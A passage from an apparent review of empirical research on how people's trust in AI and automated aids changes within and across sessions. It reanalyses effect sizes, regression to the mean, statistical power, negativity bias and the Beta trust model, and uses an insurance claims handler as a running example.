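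Average trust fell in all six groups, by between 0.22 and 0.78 points, although the paper's abstract mentions improved trust. The scale appears to have run from 1 to 7, since some averages on the same questionnaire exceed 6. Only one group's fall was significant, and the paper is inconsistent about which. The results table lists it as the group that saw a chart of the AI's past performance beside their own, but the text identifies it as the group that answered reflective questions written by the AI.

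Trust fell in all six groups, and the average across groups dropped from 5.18 to 4.80. The six falls together are stronger evidence than any one of them, because if using the AI had no effect, trust in each group would be equally likely to rise or fall, and all six would move in the same direction only one time in 32.

Driggs and Vangsness (2022), in *Changes in Trust in Automation (TIA) after performing a visual search task*, also report that trust was significantly lower at the end than at the beginning. Participants searched for a target that they could distinguish from its surroundings only by a combination of features, sometimes with the help of an automated system. The abstract gives no averages or effect size. *We have trust issues* (Driggs, 2022), which appears to describe the same study, reports a sample of 80 people. If the researchers used the usual test for paired ratings, a significant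 result with that sample implies a *d* of at least 0.22 in size.

In *TRUCE-AV*, Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues (2025) took 31 people on two simulated rides in a fully automated car, each lasting 11 to 12 minutes. The events included a pedestrian crossing the road, an ambulance in a tunnel, and heavy rain with fog. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 during the rides, ten times in the first and seven times in the second. They also answered Körber's questionnaire, but its items on trust in the system itself were given only after the rides, when the answers averaged 3.73 out of 5. The items on general propensity to trust automation averaged 3.24 before the rides and 3.37 after, which was not a significant change (*p* = 0.734). A disposition should change little in 25 minutes, so this result fits Hoff and Bashir's division of trust into layers, but it doesn't show whether people came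 to trust this particular car.

The table shows how far ratings moved in these studies. A plus sign means a rise.

| Study | Participants | Contact with the system | Scale | Before → after | Change | Share of range | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Park | 45 drivers | Read outputs on three situations | 0–100 (inferred) | 50.70 → 59.97 | +9.27 | +9% | +0.75 |
| Jayasiriwardene and colleagues | 60 online workers | About one hour | 1–5 | 3.57 → 3.85 | +0.28 | +7% | +0.58 |
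| Chen and colleagues | 108 online workers | 20 questions | 1–7 (apparently) | 5.18 → 4.80 | −0.38 | −6% | −0.33* |
| Driggs and Vangsness | 80 people | One visual search task | Not given | Fell | Not given | Not given | −0.22 or stronger |
| Bhalla and colleagues, propensity to trust | 24 people with both ratings | Two rides of 11–12 minutes | 1–5 | 3.24 → 3.37 | +0.13 | +3% | +0.07 |

\* Divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, because the paper does not give that of the changes.

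### Are the changes small?

People often describe the effect of one session on trust as small, which is fair relative to the length of the scale. The known changes cover 6% to 9% of the range. In Kim and Park's study, the average rise is equivalent to a driver marking seven of the 19 statements one point higher and the other twelve the same.

Measured by *d*, the same rises are medium for the chatbot (0.58) and close to large for the driving assistant (0.75). A small rise in points can produce a medium *d* because people's ratings changed by similar amounts. In both studies, individual changes had a standard deviation of about half a point on a five-point scale, so an average rise of a quarter of a point has a *d* of 0.5.

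A *d* calculated this way measures how consistently people's ratings moved. If individual changes follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.58 means that about 72% of people ended with a higher rating, and a *d* of 0.75 means about 77%. The share of the range measures how far ratings moved on average. Neither measure shows whether trust moved closer to the system's reliability. The AI in Chen and colleagues' study was wrong in more than a fifth of cases, so a participant who started out expecting it to be nearly perfect had good reason to lower her rating.

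Dividing by the spread of the ratings lowers the driving assistant's *d* from 0.75 to 0.67 and the chatbot's from 0.58 to 0.49. The difference is larger on another part of the questionnaire, about familiarity with similar systems. Bhalla and colleagues report a *d* of 0.22 there, but their *t* statistic gives 0.49 by the formula above, so a reader could call the same change small or medium.

How far trust moved on the scale matters more to the claims handler's manager than the effect size, *d*. In the worked example for Jian's scale, the smallest detectable change for one person was 0.67 points, or 11% of the range. The average changes in the table are all smaller than that.

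Trust also moved in different directions, rising in two of these studies and falling in two others. An average across all of them would be close to zero and would describe none of them well. The systems, tasks and questions differed too much to tell why trust rose in some studies and fell in others. Experiments that collect a rating after every trial make the effect of individual errors easier to see.

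### What else could have moved the ratings?

Trust ratings can change between two questionnaires for reasons unrelated to the system. To estimate the system's effect, researchers need a control group that fills in the same questionnaires at the same interval but does something unrelated in between. If the control group's ratings rise by 0.2 points and the users' ratings rise by 0.3, the system accounts for only about 0.1 points.

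Kim and Park, Jayasiriwardene and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues had no group that went without the AI. All six of Chen and colleagues' groups used it, so comparing them can show how the forms of help differ, but not the effect of using the AI.

Some participants may have reported more trust to please the researchers. People who rate a system, see what it can do and rate it again can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. Kim and Park had developed the assistant they asked people to judge. In the chatbot study, the researchers checked each submission for sincere effort before approving payment, and some participants may have felt that favourable answers were safer. A wish to please cannot explain all the results, because trust fell in the meal-planning and visual search studies.

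One way to account for politeness in the ratings is to give two groups systems of different accuracy without telling them which they have. Politeness should raise both groups' ratings about equally, so a difference between the groups is more likely to reflect the systems. Wilson and colleagues' drone study used this design but had too few participants.

Jayasiriwardene and colleagues asked about automated agents in general before the session and about their own chatbot after it. A patient may trust her own dentist more than dentists in general without having changed her mind about either. Similarly, the rise of 0.28 points may include a gap that existed before the session. Nearly all the participants had used chatbots before, so they could already have held a specific opinion of such systems. To measure a change, the researchers would have had to ask about the same chatbot twice, for example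 after a short introduction and again at the end.

The meal-planning study may have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues describe their measure as covering earlier experience with AI systems and trust after the task, which suggests that the first rating was about AI more broadly. The fall in trust is also harder to interpret because, in the group with written explanations, ratings of the system's reliability rose from 4.72 to 5.56 while trust fell from 5.17 to 4.89. Either people trusted the AI less despite judging it more reliable, or they understood the questions differently before and after the task.

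People can read the same question differently before and after a session. Bhalla and colleagues asked people before and after the rides whether they had experience with similar automated systems. The average answer fell significantly, from 2.46 to 2.14, even though past experience cannot shrink in 25 minutes. The researchers suggest that people interpreted "similar system" differently the second time. A driver might have counted her car's lane-keeping assistant as similar until she sat in a car that drove itself. The 0.32-point drop is 8% of the scale, slightly more than the chatbot's rise in trust, so a change in how people read a question can be as large as the changes that researchers interpret as changes in trust.

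**Regression to the mean.** Every rating is partly luck. A handler who marks the highest score in her team probably does trust the system, but she may also have been in an unusually good mood or have read the statements generously. On the next occasion her luck is likely to be more ordinary, and her score will tend to fall. Low scores tend to rise for the same reason. If the group's average and spread stay the same, the expected second score is:

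expected second score = group mean + *r* × (first score − group mean)

Here *r* is the correlation between scores on the two occasions. If the mean is 5.0 and *r* is 0.7, a handler who first scored 6.5 should score about 6.05 the second time, and one who first scored 4.0 should score about 4.3, even if neither handler's trust has changed.

In Chen and colleagues' written-explanation group, people with high initial trust tended to lower their ratings, and people with medium trust generally raised them. The researchers suggest a "calibration effect", in which experience with the AI corrected people's expectations. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern even if people had learned nothing.

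The spread of the ratings helps distinguish calibration from regression to the mean. If people in a group were converging on an accurate view of the same AI, their ratings should move closer together. Regression to the mean leaves the spread unchanged, because some people drift towards the middle while others drift away from it. In the written-explanation group, the standard deviation was 1.17 before and 1.24 after. It also grew in three of the other five groups. Estimates of spread from 18 people are rough, but these don't support calibration.

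Kim and Park make the opposite claim, that drivers with higher initial trust gained more. They base it on a correlation of 0.61 between initial and final trust, which means only that people who started high tended to finish high. Their own figures imply a different result for the gains. Multiplying the correlation by the ratio of the two standard deviations gives the expected difference in final trust for each point of difference in initial trust:

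0.61 × 15.16 / 12.18 ≈ 0.76

A driver who began 10 points above another would on average finish 7.6 points above, having gained 2.4 points less. The relation is weak enough to be chance in a sample of 45, but it is not in the direction the researchers describe.

Regression to the mean does not normally move a whole group's average, so it cannot explain the overall rise in Kim and Park's study or the overall fall in Chen and colleagues'. It does move the average of participants selected for their extreme scores. Suppose a manager sends the ten most distrustful handlers to a demonstration. Their average beforehand is 3.0, and the average of all staff is 5.0. With an *r* of 0.7, we would expect them to average 3.6 on a second questionnaire even without the demonstration. To measure the demonstration's effect, the manager could choose twenty distrustful handlers, send ten at random and compare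 the two halves.

### How many people does a study need?

Statistical power is the probability that a study will produce a significant result if an effect of a given size really exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. For a change within the same people, the number needed is roughly:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power target, since 80% of a bell curve lies below the point 0.84 standard deviations above its mean. For this formula, *d* must be the mean change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. A *d* of 0.5 requires 31 people, and a *d* of 0.2 requires 196. These numbers rise to 34 and 199 after a correction for estimating the standard deviation from the sample. Because *d* is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people.

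The studies of 45 and 60 people were therefore large enough to detect medium changes, but Chen and colleagues planned their groups of 18 to detect large ones. With 18 people, a study has about an even chance of detecting a medium change and roughly a one-in-eight chance of detecting a small one. Trust fell in six groups, significantly in only one, and a real but modest decline could easily produce that pattern in groups of this size. The five non-significant results therefore don't show that trust held steady.

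People often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no change, but the data may be equally compatible with a change that matters. In the automated-car study, Bhalla and colleagues calculated that they needed 27 to 34 people to detect a medium effect. They recruited 31, but only 24 provided both ratings of propensity to trust. The observed *d* was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.35 to 0.49, so people's propensity to trust may have stayed the same, fallen noticeably or risen by a medium amount.

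The maritime survey is more informative because it had 66 people. If its *p*-value of 0.936 is correct, the interval for the difference between the two scenarios runs from about −0.24 to 0.26, which rules out a medium difference but leaves a small one possible. This result applies only to two sets of images with correct advice, not to the change from before to after the survey.

To show that trust is stable, researchers have to decide in advance what size of change is too small to matter, then show that all the plausible values for the change fall within that limit. This is called an equivalence test. If the limit is a *d* of 0.2 in either direction and trust does not change, a study needs about 215 people for an 80% chance of showing stability. An insurer that pilots a system with 20 handlers has only a slightly better than even chance of detecting a medium change in their trust, so a non-significant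 result would be weak evidence that their trust had stayed the same.

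## How do single correct and wrong outputs change trust?

Ratings before and after a session give only the net change in trust. To see how trust changes during the session, some researchers ask for a rating after every output or every few outputs.

In *User Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf (2016) asked 15 postgraduate students and university staff to label the passages of an interview transcript by topic, which took 60 to 90 minutes. After the first three passages, a program labelled the rest, and participants accepted or corrected its labels. One group also saw reasons for the program's labels. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 at intervals during the task and afterwards. In the group that saw reasons, trust peaked in the middle of the task and then fell back to its starting level. In the other group, trust started low and declined.

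A single rating at the end would have missed the rise and fall. But the study can't show that the reasons caused that pattern. Holliday and colleagues plot the ratings of only two people per group, chosen for their informative comments, and overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups. They also don't report how often the program was right at each stage, so the later fall may have been a sensible response to worse labels. Experiments with simulated systems avoid this problem.

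### How soon does trust settle?

Yu, Conway and colleagues (2017), in *User Trust Dynamics*, gave 21 people, mostly university students, a simulated job in a factory that makes drinking glasses. A light came on when an automatic monitor judged a glass to be faulty, and participants had no other information about the glass. They passed each glass or sent it for examination, learned at once whether it was faulty, and rated their trust in the monitor from 1 to 7. Over 45 minutes, each participant handled 30 glasses with each of four monitors, which were right 100%, 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The perfect monitor always came first, and the others followed in random order.

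Trust in the three imperfect monitors began at about 0.6, with ratings rescaled so that 0 was the lowest a person ever gave and 1 the highest. It levelled off after 20 to 25 glasses for the 90% and 80% monitors and after 26 for the 70% monitor. Trust in the perfect monitor reached the maximum after 13 glasses.

Average trust over the last five glasses correlated with the monitors' accuracy at 0.9996. This is weak evidence that people judged accuracy precisely, because the correlation uses only four points, one average per monitor. Four averages that rise in the right order often correlate very strongly with accuracy, even if the steps between them are uneven. For example, averages of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 give a correlation of 0.99.

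Averaging also hides the differences between people. Yu and colleagues report an *F* statistic of 27.03, with 3 and 80 degrees of freedom, for the effect of accuracy on the final ratings. From this, a reader can calculate the share of the variance in individual ratings that accuracy explained:

(3 × 27.03) / (3 × 27.03 + 80) ≈ 0.50

That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71. The correlation would probably be weaker in the original ratings, because the rescaling removed some of the differences in how people use a seven-point scale.

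The experiment shows that a group's average trust can sort systems into the right order within 30 outputs, but a high correlation does not mean that trust was calibrated. Final averages of 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00 would correlate perfectly with the four accuracies, even though trust in a monitor that is wrong three times in ten would be only 0.03 lower than trust in one that is never wrong.

Yu and colleagues advise measuring trust only after it has settled. By their count, thirty claims would be just enough for the claims handler. But the glasses in their study were all alike, and participants learned after each one whether the monitor had been right, while the handler may not hear about a wrong payment for months.

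### Why the same error can cost more or less trust

An operator's trust may depend on the outcome of the task as well as on whether the advice was right. To separate the two, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (*Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 2021) showed 75 adults 150 pictures. In each of 40 trials, participants then chose which of two pictures they had seen before. They gave a first answer, saw an automated aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and learned whether that answer was correct. Then they rated their trust in the aid on a line scored from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

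| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

When people first answered correctly and then received wrong advice, their trust in the aid fell by 5.0 points if their final answer was wrong and by 3.7 points if it was right (*d* = 0.36). Yang and colleagues attribute this difference to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. The advice was wrong in both cases, so it was equally strong evidence against the aid.

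Being misled by the aid, rather than getting a bad result, could also explain the larger loss of trust. With only two pictures to choose from, people who went from the right answer to the wrong one must have switched to the aid's answer, and those who kept the right answer must have ignored the aid. People who followed the aid may also have trusted it more beforehand, so their trust had further to fall. When the aid confirmed an answer that was already wrong, the result was just as bad, but the loss was 4.2 points, compared with 5.0 for people who switched to the wrong answer. This difference narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.07).

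The claims handler may lose more trust in the system after following a wrong recommendation than after catching one, and an error she never hears about does not reduce her trust. Two handlers who receive the same thirty recommendations could therefore finish with different levels of trust.

*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern among professionals. Fifty licensed US pharmacists compared pictures of filled prescriptions with reference images and accepted or rejected each one. They could see the AI's judgement from the start for 100 prescriptions, saw it only if it contradicted their decision for another 100, and had no AI for a third 100. After each AI-assisted decision, they learned whether they and the AI had been right, and they rated their trust from 0 to 100. The AI was a real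 image-recognition model with 98.5% accuracy, but the researchers chose images on which it was right only about 79% of the time so that pharmacists would see enough errors.

When the AI wrongly rejected a correctly filled prescription, trust fell by about 18 points if the pharmacist had already accepted the prescription, and by about 16 if the AI's judgement was visible from the start. Trust fell by about 11 points when the pharmacist had made the same mistake and no warning appeared. This last estimate is imprecise (95% interval 5.6 to 16.0) because pharmacists rarely made the mistake. Kim and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory because the pharmacists' decisions determined which situation they were in. They also note that the warnings interrupted people's work, which could explain part of the larger loss.

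The severity and timing of an error may also matter. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 online participants to imagine being either military operators or social media moderators. Each person reviewed 14 images that an AI had classified. The AI made either no error or one false alarm, which was severe or minor. Any error came first, last or at a random position, and participants rated their trust only once, at the end, on a scale from 1 to 5.

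| | Error first | Error last | Error at random | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe-error groups | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Minor-error groups | 3.24 | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.26 |

A severe error lowered trust, and trust was lowest when that error came last. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." A minor error made almost no difference to trust, wherever it came.

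The evidence on severity is stronger than the evidence on timing. The averages of the two groups that saw no errors differ by 0.14, so gaps of that size can arise by chance or from the choice of images. The gap between a severe error at the end and one at the beginning is 0.26, but the researchers do not list it among the significant differences. When they left out the groups without errors, the evidence that the effect of timing depends on severity also weakened (*p* = 0.08).

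All the significant comparisons between individual groups were in the military scenario, and Freel and colleagues conclude that people are more sensitive to late, severe errors there. But trust was lower after a late, severe error than with no error in both scenarios, by 0.85 points in the military one and 0.55 in the social media one. The effects of severity and timing did not differ significantly between the scenarios, and each of the study's 16 groups had only about 23 people.

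### Continuity, negativity bias and stabilisation

Yang and colleagues list three regularities in how trust changes from one output to the next. Continuity means trust after one output is close to trust after the previous one. Negativity bias means a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it. Stabilisation means an average person's trust settles over repeated use of the same system.

Kim and colleagues tested all three with the pharmacists. Neighbouring ratings correlated strongly, and the correlation weakened the further apart the ratings were. Ratings changed by an average of 2.98 points after a correct output and 15.80 points after an error. The changes also became smaller with experience, by about 0.4 points with each further error. At that rate, the twenty-first error would lower trust by about 8 points less than the first.

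When a handler gives a rating after every trial, continuity means that neighbouring ratings contain much of the same information. Forty ratings from one handler are therefore far less informative than one rating from each of forty handlers.

Several experiments found a negativity bias, in which failures lowered trust more than successes raised it. In Lee and Moray's simulated pasteurisation plant, trust rose mildly while a pump worked and fell sharply after faults on trials 26 and 40. In Yu and colleagues' glass-factory experiment, one failure lowered trust by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it took about four successes in a row to raise it by 0.20. In the picture-memory experiment, the losses in trust were roughly three times as large as the gains.

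If a success adds about 1.5 points and a failure removes about 4.3, as in the picture-memory experiment, trust holds steady when an aid is right about 74% of the time:

4.3 / (1.5 + 4.3) ≈ 0.74

This fits the glass factory results, where trust declined for the 70% monitor but not for the 80% monitor. Yu and colleagues suggest that the threshold lies between the two.

They also claim that each further failure in a row reduces trust more than the one before. Trust fell by a total of 0.17 after one failure, 0.32 after two and 0.58 after three. The second failure therefore added 0.15, slightly less than the first, and only the third, which added 0.26, supports the claim. Runs of three failures were rare. If errors were placed at random, only about 15 to 20 such runs would occur among all 21 participants.

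The size of the bias among the pharmacists is also doubtful. Each block of 100 prescriptions had 79 correct AI outputs and 21 errors. If the average gain was 2.98 points and the average loss was 15.80, the total change over a block would be:

79 × 2.98 − 21 × 15.80 ≈ −96

If correct outputs raised trust by an average of 2.98 points on the 100-point scale and errors lowered it by 15.80, the average pharmacist would have had to begin each block with almost complete trust and finish with almost none. The actual average gain must therefore have been larger, or the actual average loss smaller. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that the researchers excluded extreme changes before the analysis. If a rating fell by 40 points after an error and rose by 40 after the next correct output, the rise may have been excluded as extreme while the fall was kept. For the picture-memory experiment, the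 same calculation gives a believable rise of about 14 points over 40 trials with the 80% aid.

The evidence that trust stabilises has a different weakness. Changes in the ratings may have shrunk because people had learned how good the system was, or because they were tired of rating it. Some of Yu and colleagues' participants complained that 30 ratings per monitor were too many, and the pharmacists gave 200 each.

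### The Beta model

Lee and Moray's model of trust, from 1992, predicts a rating from the previous rating, the system's performance and any faults. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a simpler rule that produces all three regularities. They describe a person's trust by a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. The predicted trust is the mean of the curve:

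trust = α / (α + β)

The model adds a fixed amount to α after each success and a different fixed amount to β after each failure. Guo and Yang estimate both amounts separately for each person.

Suppose that the claims handler begins with α = 6 and β = 4, so her trust is 6/10, or 0.60. Each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 2 to β. She sees nine correct recommendations and then a wrong one:

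| | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| After nine successes | 15 | 4 | 15/19 = 0.79 |
| After one failure | 15 | 6 | 15/21 = 0.71 |

Nine successes raise her trust by 0.19, and a single failure then lowers it by 0.08. The model has continuity because each step starts from the previous α and β, and negativity bias because a failure adds more to β than a success adds to α. It has stabilisation because α and β keep growing, so each new output changes her trust less. A failure on the first claim would have lowered her trust from 0.60 to 0.50. After 90 successes and 10 failures (α = 96, β = 24), another failure would lower it only from 0.80 to 0.79.

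The model also gives the level at which trust settles if the system's reliability stays the same. With these amounts and a reliability of 90%, it is:

(0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) ≈ 0.82

If the handler's trust is a forecast of how often the system is right, she would trust it too little however long she worked with it, because she counts every failure twice.

For reliabilities of 80% and 70%, the same calculation gives 0.67 and 0.54. These amounts are only illustrative, but the results are not far from the average trust ratings at the end of the picture-memory experiment, which were 82, 74 and 57 out of 100 for the 90%, 80% and 70% aids. However, trust ratings are not forecasts of accuracy, and the same people averaged only 65, 54 and 51 on Jian's questionnaire afterwards.

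**Negativity bias without a bias.** Failures can have larger effects even if a person weighs all evidence equally. Suppose the handler adds 1 for a success and also 1 for a failure. From the same start, a success raises her trust from 0.60 to 0.64, and a failure lowers it to 0.55, so the failure still has the larger effect. In general:

loss from a failure / gain from a success = trust / (1 − trust)

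At a trust of 0.75, a failure lowers trust three times as much as a success raises it, because someone who expects success learns little from seeing it. The threefold difference in the picture-memory experiment is therefore compatible with even-handed learning. But if this explanation is right, the ratio should be larger for the 90% aid, which people trusted more, than for the 70% aid. Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the changes, although with about 25 people per group they could have missed one.

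**How well does the model fit?** *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) reports that Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had worked with four simulated drones. Its predictions typically missed people's trust ratings by about seven points on a 100-point scale (a root-mean-square error of 0.072). Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues report that it outperformed two earlier models, including Lee and Moray's. But because of continuity, a forecast that repeats a person's last rating may also come close, so a small error alone is weak evidence that the model describes how trust works.

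Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also state that the model assumes the system's ability stays constant, each output is either good or bad, and the person learns immediately which it is. The claims handler's work violates the last assumption. Suppose that 3 of her 30 recommendations are wrong and she misses all three. They look like successes to her, so α rises to 36, β stays at 4, and her trust reaches 0.90. If she had caught them, α would be 33, β would be 10, and her trust would be 0.77. When she misses the errors, the model describes how her trust follows the performance she saw, which was better than the system's actual performance.

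**The order of outcomes.** In the example, the failure came after the nine successes. If it comes first, β rises to 6 and trust falls to 0.50. The nine successes then raise α to 15, and trust ends at 15/21, or 0.71, as before. The order does not affect the final value because the model only adds up successes and failures. It therefore cannot produce a first-impression effect, in which early outcomes count for more, or a recency effect, in which late ones do.

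In other models, the effect of old experience fades. In a simple one, trust after each output is 90% of the previous trust, plus 0.1 if the output was correct. If trust starts at 0.60, nine successes followed by a failure bring it to 0.76, while a failure followed by nine successes brings it to 0.82. A late error therefore lowers final trust more than an early one, as Freel and colleagues' averages suggest for severe errors. But because early outcomes count for less over time, these models cannot explain a lasting first impression either. Early outcomes would have to change how people respond to later ones.

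### What happens when reliability changes?

The systems in Yu and colleagues' and Yang and colleagues' experiments each had a fixed reliability. *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024) changed the system's reliability over 300 trials in which people identified the dominant colour of an image with the help of an automated recommendation. Trust started high and fell in a group whose system declined from 100% to 50% reliability, but it also fell in a group whose system improved from 50% to 100%. In a second experiment, trust rose in a group whose system improved from 70% to 100%.

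Participants received no feedback on their accuracy, so they may not have been able to tell that the system was improving. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, therefore repeated the comparison with feedback after every trial. Eighty online workers judged whether images with a 51 to 49 color split contained more orange or more blue. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the assistant's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants rated their trust after every ten trials.

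Trust showed no significant change across the blocks in either group, but it was higher throughout in the group that began with a reliable assistant. By the end, both groups had received 225 correct and 75 wrong recommendations, in opposite order, so the Beta model would predict the same final trust for both. With the amounts from the handler's example, predicted trust would fall from 0.93 after the first block to 0.60 in the group that began with a reliable assistant, and rise from 0.36 to 0.60 in the other. The lasting gap observed between the groups looks like a first-impression effect, which the model cannot produce.

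The statistics leave some doubt about how flat trust was. Holland and Neyedli report 452 error degrees of freedom for the difference between the groups, but only 80 people took part. This suggests the analysis treated the averages from each person's six blocks as if they came from six different people. If so, the difference between the groups is less certain than it appears, and the test may have missed gradual changes within each person.

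Feedback alone cannot explain why trust followed reliability in some experiments and not in others. Participants received feedback in the glass factory and picture-memory experiments, where trust followed reliability, but also in Holland and Neyedli's experiment, where it did not.

Constant reliability explains part of the difference. If a system stays right 80% of the time, its user only has to form one impression, and every further output helps. When the system's reliability changes, the earlier outputs become misleading, and the user has to notice the change and discount what they have learned. This is harder if their impression has already stabilised, because each new output then has less effect on it.

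A system's starting reliability probably also matters. With two possible answers, a 50% reliable system is no better than a coin toss, and people may stop paying attention to it. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, suggest that starting with such a system may keep trust from developing. No system in the glass factory or the picture-memory experiment was less than 70% reliable, and trust rose in the group that started at 70% in Rittenberg and colleagues' second experiment. But a poor start cannot explain why trust did not fall in the group that received feedback while their assistant declined from 100%. Holland and Neyedli suggest that these people decided early on that the assistant was good and then became less critical.

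The timing of the questions may also have contributed. Yu and colleagues asked about trust immediately after each result, as did Yang and colleagues. Participants who had just seen an error may have felt that a lower rating was expected. Holland and Neyedli asked after every tenth trial, when the latest error was often several trials old. None of these experiments varied how often people rated their trust. Researchers could test this explanation by giving two groups the same outputs and feedback, and asking one group to rate its trust after every trial and the other after every tenth.

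An insurer therefore can't assume that its handlers' trust will adjust when an update makes the AI system less reliable, even if they learn the result of every claim.

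## What happens to trust over later sessions?

Most operators use a system for months, so a manager who asks about trust after the first session usually wants to know what will happen in later sessions. Some researchers have brought volunteers back several times and asked about their trust each time. Software companies can also record what their customers do over hundreds of sessions, but these records seldom include a trust rating.

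### Three sessions with a housing assistant

In *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) tested how trust responds when a system's accuracy changes between sessions. They recruited people through Prolific for three sessions, two days apart. Of the 255 people in the first session, 203 completed all three, and the researchers analysed the results of 201.

Each session had two tasks. Each task described someone looking for a home, and participants had to find the one house out of twelve that met all of that person's requirements. They could look through the houses themselves or click a button to get a suggestion from an "intelligent system". If they got a suggestion, they could submit it at once or check its details first. A correct answer earned a £0.25 bonus. At the end of each session, participants filled in Jian's trust scale.

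In each session, the system's two suggestions were either both right or both wrong. Three sessions give eight possible sequences, from right every time to wrong every time, and each sequence had 24 to 26 participants.

Trust changed between sessions, but session number alone had no significant effect (*p* = 0.881). In every session, four groups received right suggestions and four received wrong ones, so rises in some groups cancelled out falls in others. The interaction between session and order was large, accounting for 49% of the variance that the other effects left unexplained. Trust fell significantly in all four groups in which a session with wrong suggestions followed one with right suggestions.

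The trust results come from fewer than the study's 201 participants. Tolmeijer and colleagues excluded 26 who never asked for a suggestion, which leaves 175. But the 146 error degrees of freedom for eight groups imply that the analysis included only 154. If the other 21 were people who stopped asking for suggestions after bad advice, leaving them out would make trust in the groups that got bad advice look higher than it was.

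### Does a first impression last?

The researchers conclude that first impressions matter across sessions. Their main evidence is that people who received correct suggestions only in the first session had higher average trust over the three sessions than people who received them only in the last (*p* = 0.013) or in none (*p* = 0.027). People who received them only in the last session did not have significantly higher average trust than people who received them in none (*p* = 0.960).

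However, an average over three ratings favours early good sessions even if first impressions have no special force. Suppose that trust starts at 4 on the seven-point scale. After each session, it moves halfway from its previous level towards 6 if the suggestions were right, or towards 2 if they were wrong:

| Suggestions | After session 1 | After session 2 | After session 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
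| Right, wrong, wrong | 5.00 | 3.50 | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| Wrong, right, wrong | 3.00 | 4.50 | 3.25 | 3.58 |
| Wrong, wrong, right | 3.00 | 2.50 | 4.25 | 3.25 |

This rule gives the latest session the most weight, which is the opposite of a first-impression effect. Yet the group with the good first session has the highest average trust, because some of its early trust carries over into two later ratings. The group with the good last session ends with the most trust, but the study stops before any of it can carry over.

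Average trust also did not differ significantly between people whose only good session was the first and people who had a bad first session followed by two good ones (*p* = 0.325). Under the same rule, these averages would be 3.75 and 4.25. A study with about 19 people per group could easily miss a difference of half a point, so this result is weak evidence that a good start makes up for bad advice later.

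A more direct test is to compare groups in the last session that differ only in what happened in the first. The paper's figures on behaviour allow this. The table shows how many of the people who opened the system's suggestion in the third session then submitted it, for the first and second task:

| Suggestions in sessions 2 and 3 | After a wrong first session | After a right first session |
|---|---|---|
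| Wrong, wrong | 13%, 14% | 7%, 21% |
| Right, wrong | 6%, 6% | 11%, 11% |
| Wrong, right | 67%, 73% | 71%, 93% |
| Right, right | 53%, 72% | 84%, 89% |

Most of these comparisons favour the people whose first session was good. The largest gap is between 53% and 84%, or about 9 of 17 people and 16 of 19. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that a bad first session left people more cautious four days later.

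The accuracy of the current suggestion mattered far more. In the third session, people submitted most of the right suggestions and few of the wrong ones, whatever had happened earlier. They could check a house's details before submitting it, so many of them probably rejected wrong suggestions because they saw the mismatch.

### Recovery after a bad start

Tolmeijer and colleagues found that when a bad first session was followed by two good ones, trust rose significantly after the second session and again after the third. They had expected no significant recovery, and they suggest that people may have thought the system was learning. The halfway rule would also produce two rises, from 3.00 to 4.50 and then to 5.25, even if people did not think this.

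Trust can recover only if people keep using the system. In the group that received wrong suggestions every time, 54% of participants opened the suggestion in the first task, but only 29% did in the last. In the group whose suggestions were wrong for two sessions and then right, 63% opened them in each task of the third session. Participants who opened none could not discover that the system had improved.

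Participants in this experiment also lost only a small bonus when they submitted the wrong house. A handler who wrongly refuses a claim may face a complaint, and trust might take longer to recover after an error like that.

### Does trust develop slowly?

The paper describes trust as developing slowly, based on comparisons between sessions with the same accuracy. Trust mostly changed in the expected direction between these sessions, but not significantly. For example, it fell slightly from session to session in the group that always received wrong suggestions.

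Trust fell significantly when a bad session followed a good one, even though each session contained only two suggestions, so people had seen at most two wrong ones. Trust therefore changed quickly when the system's accuracy changed, but slowly when another session confirmed what people already thought. Researchers have observed the same stabilisation within single sessions.

The slow downward trends could also be due to chance, because they were small and not statistically significant in groups of about 19 people. The researchers suggest adding more sessions to find out whether the trends become significant or level off.

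The experiment also made the system's changes unusually obvious, because its suggestions went from all correct to all wrong and participants could verify each one in about a minute. If the accuracy of the handler's system fell from 97% to 90%, she would see about two more errors in thirty claims, and only if she checked them all.

### Four simulated weeks with a robot

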